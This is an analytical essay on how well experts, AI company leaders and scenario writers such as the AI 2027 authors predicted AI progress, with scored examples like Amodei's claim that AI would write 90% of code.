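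The pattern is clear in forecasts about mathematics, where researchers thought a goal was slightly further off after another year of progress. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem or something as hard. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers again in December 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), and Todd gives their median date for the same kind of achievement as about 2054, which was 30 years away.

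OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came 21 months later, 28 years before the median forecast of 2054. This doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since a sensible researcher could have given that median and still allowed a small chance of success by 2026. But the olympiad result was also a surprise, as superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance. Todd put the chance of success on a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and the median LEAP expert put it at 10%. Different groups answered different questions over three years, and all of them thought it unlikely that AI would become good at mathematics so soon.

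### Forecasters who had seen unreleased models

Most of these experts were not insiders. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed had published at conferences, and many work at universities. The XPT's specialists and most of LEAP's panellists were not insiders either. Their record is useful evidence on whether knowledge of AI makes people expect too much, but it is little help in judging whether early access does.

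None of these studies compares forecasters who had used unreleased models with those who had not, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published such a comparison. LEAP comes closest, with its 20 panellists from leading companies, but a median of all the experts would reveal little about those panellists' forecasts. Even if all 20 had given the highest forecasts on the panel, the unweighted median of all 339 experts would be no higher than the 53rd percentile of the other 319.

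Insiders may also decline to forecast when they already know the answer. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader thought they should have used the information, since forecasting markets are meant to be accurate. A third replied that people who learn a company's secrets have a duty to keep them.

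The third reader has the better argument, but the participant's silence distorts the record. Suppose that ten of 100 experts know a result in advance and give it a 95% chance, while the rest give it 25%, as the XPT's experts did for MMLU. The average is 32% if everyone answers but 25% if the ten stay silent, which makes the experts appear to know less than they do. Forecasts are most likely to be missing where access mattered most, so accuracy studies probably underestimate the value of access, though they can't show by how much.

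Surveys that do separate insiders from other people have found large differences, but mostly on questions that nobody can score yet. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at leading AI companies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the results that surprised the forecasters.

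Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. At least some of them must be wrong, but too few of the field's forecasts have been resolved to show which ones.

Outsiders' reactions to inside information give some idea of how useful it is to skilled forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) after METR estimated from internal data, much of it redacted, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They were forecasting when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After reading METR's estimate,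 they all moved their forecasts earlier by a year or more, and thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

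## How company leaders' dated predictions turned out

Company leaders see unreleased models, and some have made public predictions with dates. Early access should help most with predictions for the next year or so, because the models that will decide the outcome may already be in training. Leaders' short-range predictions are therefore a better test of inside knowledge than their dates for AGI. But these predictions are harder to score than survey answers, because leaders make them in interviews, usually without defining their terms, and other people later argue about what they meant.

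### Ninety per cent of the code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asked about jobs. He said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by 10 September 2025 at the latest (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In 12 months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still decide what an app should do, how it should work with other code and whether the design was secure.

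Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant when he predicted that AI would write 90% of it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research about seven months after the prediction, took the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code, and concluded that the claim was untrue even there. Amodei disagreed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that within Anthropic and several companies it works with, "that is absolutely true now".

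Anthropic's best users had AI writing 90% of their code soon after the deadline, if they hadn't already. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in late January that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, hadn't written any code by hand for more than two months. But the head of a programming agent is more likely than almost anyone to reach 100%. Google's chief executive said that AI generated 50% of the company's new code in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Google was still short of 90% seven months after the deadline.

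For the software industry as a whole, the prediction failed badly. Soon after the six months ran out, the technology news site The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. This estimate was a chatbot's summary of surveys, not a measurement, but later surveys gave figures close to 40%. Technology professionals told the company Sonar that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

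EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The odds that an agent wrote the first draft roughly tripled in those six months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the agents' share would pass 90% in autumn 2027, about two years after Amodei's deadline.

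A third way to read the claim is that AI would do 90% of the work of making software. If writing code takes 30% of a team's time and AI instantly does 90% of it, AI has taken over only 27% of the work, and the team is about 1.4 times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI also lets people produce code of very low value with little effort.

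Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) studied 300 million records of coding, task-tracking and meetings at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent a larger share of it back for changes.

| Whose code, or what work | By September 2025 | Later |
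|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own code | Doubtful | True by October 2025, according to Amodei |
| The whole industry's code | False | Around half in 2026, according to surveys |
| The work of making software | False | Still false, but Amodei had said people would keep part of this work |

On LessWrong, jessicata, who compiles a yearly list of AI predictions, graded the claim "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural way to measure code. Amodei was discussing what AI would do to jobs, so his prediction is best read as being about the whole industry. Read that way, it was wrong, and selection of evidence may help explain why. Amodei introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", and the findings of Anthropic's leaders depend largely on their own staff and customers, who adopt its models much faster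 than most software firms do.

### Altman, Musk and Schmidt

In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote "may", no outcome could have proved the sentence false, but the website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. That grade seems too harsh for programming, where Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, but fair for most other work. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched that July to do tasks such as booking travel, struggled to attract widespread use.

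In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata graded this prediction mostly false, noting that models' uneven abilities make it difficult to judge, and AI Forecast Ledger graded it missed. Eight months after the deadline, the forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) found that AI agents were still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, a task many people manage without special training.

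In 2025 Musk predicted "digital superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, for that year or "next year for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and the best models still miscount objects in pictures that most people find easy. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that Musk had also promised, in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, that fully self-driving cars would arrive within about a year. A predicted date that moves back a year every year contains no information about the rate of progress.

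Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, made a far more accurate prediction. In July 2025 he thought it likely that AI "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee what happened. In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

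Nobody has defined a test for a world-class mathematician, so the exact date is debatable. In January, Planned Obsolescence gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal or conference in 2026. By August it judged that AI had done so "in spirit", though several people doubted that agents could explain their proofs well enough for publication. It is unclear whether Schmidt had seen unreleased models, so early access may have played no part in his successful prediction.

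### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. The company set the goal, did the work and judged the result itself, and interns have no standard level of ability. The next month, OpenAI's agents working without help still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them.

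A company can also move staff and computing power towards its own goal, but it can't make a forecast about the whole industry come true that way. Meeting the goal is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can carry out a plan than that its leaders can foresee how AI will develop.

Another OpenAI prediction, recorded by jessicata, was much too cautious. The company expected AI to be able to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In May 2026 its own model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős, and a Navier–Stokes result followed four months later. OpenAI may have deliberately promised little, but the error is hard to explain if early access and hand-picked examples always make insiders expect too much.

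### Six months that took six to 18

Todd's rule, that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, roughly fits some of these cases. AI may have been writing 90% of Anthropic's code within about seven months of Amodei's prediction. Schmidt's prediction about mathematicians came true about when he said it would. But by October 2026, 19 months after Amodei's prediction, AI was still writing only about half of the industry's code.

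Altman's and Musk's predictions are harder to compare with Todd's rule, since each covered about a year instead of six months. If the rule allows any prediction to take up to three times as long as the leader said, it is difficult to refute, because neither prediction could contradict it until about the end of 2027.

It also matters whether events arrive later than leaders predict by a fixed amount or by a multiple. If events are up to a year late however far ahead the prediction, something leaders expect in three years will take at most four, so they would be about right about the rate of progress while overrating the level. If everything takes up to three times as long as they expect, three years could become nine, and they would be badly wrong about the rate. Six-month predictions can't show which is true, because an event that takes three times as long as the predicted six months is also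 a year late. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that progress had gone about as expected, give or take "a year or two here and there", which sounds more like a fixed error, though this was a self-assessment.

Survey respondents all answer the same questions, whereas a scorer must choose which of a leader's many remarks to count and how to interpret them. Todd also has a personal stake in whether the executives were right. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of falling for chief executives' hype. If those executives were nearly right, so was Todd. Todd admits getting two of the scored forecasts wrong, both by being too cautious, which is the least embarrassing mistake for someone accused of hype.

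Anyone can check Todd's figures for surveys and benchmarks, so this stake matters mainly for the verdict on leaders. The choice of period matters too. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and it did. After 18 months of fast progress, people who always predict it will look well informed even if they have no special knowledge.

### AI 2027

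*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the near future with many checkable numbers. In it, an AI company's models automate its programming and then its research, leading to superhuman AI within a few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, OpenAI hired Daniel Kokotajlo the year after his 2021 blog post, which described the next few years of AI surprisingly well. The post had promised a sequel, but Kokotajlo could say less in public while working at OpenAI and wrote it only after leaving. The public therefore got his detailed forecast only after his early access had ended.

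Kokotajlo's group grades its own scenario by estimating how fast events are moving compared with it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average across categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging across the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, partly because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

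The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and how they are averaged. Sixteen months after the story's publication, events were therefore roughly where the story had them after 11 to 14 months, or two to five months behind.

Some of the rise from 65% may come from changes to the list of predictions. The August update dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by then, but it reached only 74.5%. The update also dropped some predictions about computing power, which may have lowered the figure. The group says its biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but it hadn't.

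A pace below 100% doesn't prove that the authors expected too much. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* points out that the story wasn't any author's median forecast, and the authors later added a note saying that 2027 was only their most likely year. Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, had a median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman AI programmer. If one arrives in 2028, it will be later than in the scenario but earlier than Lifland's median.

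By November, the result of the comparison depended heavily on the measure used. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

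Naam used records of real work and reached the opposite conclusion. The scenario implied that models could handle tasks more than 110 times as long as those they were completing at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google. Both findings can be right, because METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks.

### Who picks the list

AI Forecast Ledger records "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions and marked only one correct, a bet by the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The misses included all three settled predictions by company leaders, which came from Amodei, Altman and Musk. Adding Schmidt's prediction about mathematicians and OpenAI's predictions of a research intern and "very small discoveries" would bring the leaders' record to three correct out of six, but that choice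 of additions is as open to challenge as the original list.

The predictions that get the most attention are usually bold. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within 12 to 18 months. His claim was more modest than Amodei's, and the Ledger doesn't include it. Leaders also remember selectively. In the same talk as the 90% prediction, Amodei recalled that around 2019 "people like me" had foreseen models that would earn billions of dollars and help people program within five years. People who held similar beliefs about a technology that failed have no reason to bring them up.

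Other predictions are worded too vaguely to be proved wrong. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) complains that words such as "may" and "could" let people claim partial credit for almost anything. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match a Nobel laureate's in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define it more precisely before estimating its probability at about 6%. Under a looser definition, the models that proved famous theorems this year might already qualify.

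The scoring method can matter as much as the choice of predictions. On a pass-or-fail list, a prediction that AI will do something by 2030 counts as a success if it happens in 2026, even though the forecaster expected slower progress, and as a failure if it happens in 2031. Such lists can therefore reveal overestimates of the pace of progress, but rarely underestimates.

Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata collected, eight overestimated AI progress and only one, jessicata's own, clearly underestimated it. This seems to contradict Todd's finding that almost everyone expected too little, but only two of the 11 predictions came from company leaders. jessicata also points out a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive.

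One of the eight gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI solved one about nine months after the deadline. The list marks the prediction false, while the researchers whose median date for a similar achievement was 2054 haven't missed a deadline. Todd's method, which measures how far off a forecast was, ranks the 2025 prediction above theirs.

The share of failed predictions in a collection can depend heavily on which predictions the compiler includes, as two more collections show. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) accepts only predictions that failed or are still open. It includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts, including those that failed.

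| List | Predictions settled | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | 5 | 1 |
| jessicata, predictions about 2025 | 11 | 1, and 1 partly |
| State of AI Report | 69 | 33, and 13 partly |
| Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Failures only | 0 by design |

The State of AI Report chooses and grades its own forecasts, so it can make success easy. But it publishes all of them, so it can't quietly drop the ones that failed. No comparable list exists for company leaders. To make one, someone would have to record every dated prediction that a group of leaders made in a given year, decide what would count as success, and wait for the dates to pass.

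### What models can do and what people do with them

Early access should help leaders predict what models will be able to do, because they have already seen some of it. It helps much less with predicting how quickly other organisations will change how they work, and may even mislead leaders about this, because their own organisation adopts AI unusually fast.

Amodei's 90% was a prediction about both capability and adoption. One way to separate them is to ask whether someone who made full use of the best models could have reached 90% by the deadline. Cherny had stopped writing code by hand by about late November 2025, less than three months after the deadline, so for an expert working on a suitable project, the capability prediction was off by at most a few months. The industry as a whole was around half a year or more behind him, so most of the error was about adoption.

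Schmidt's prediction was almost purely about capability, since a proof counts as soon as one model finds it, even if mathematicians work the same way as before. Musk's was also about capability, and it failed because models remained worse than ordinary people at many things. The agents Altman predicted fell short in both capability and their effect on how firms work. Agents for everyday tasks were unreliable, and where coding agents did work well, firms still had to review what they produced.

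Graders can also confuse what AI can do with its effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject Hinton's career advice, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021. Even if it could, hospitals might have needed more radiologists because scans became more common or the law required a doctor to sign off on each one.

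Some predictions about adoption have also been too low. Revenue has repeatedly beaten forecasts. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted that OpenAI's revenue would be about $18 billion a year at the end of 2025, and it was about $20 billion. Firms can buy subscriptions quickly, but they may need years to reorganise around what the software can do.

Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of error a prediction contains. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave about an 80% chance that AI agents would be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of the year, including the invitations, food and cake. By August every component seemed to exist, but its author knew of no documented case. The agents might still have been too unreliable, or perhaps no parent had wanted to spend that much time and money setting up an agent to do it.
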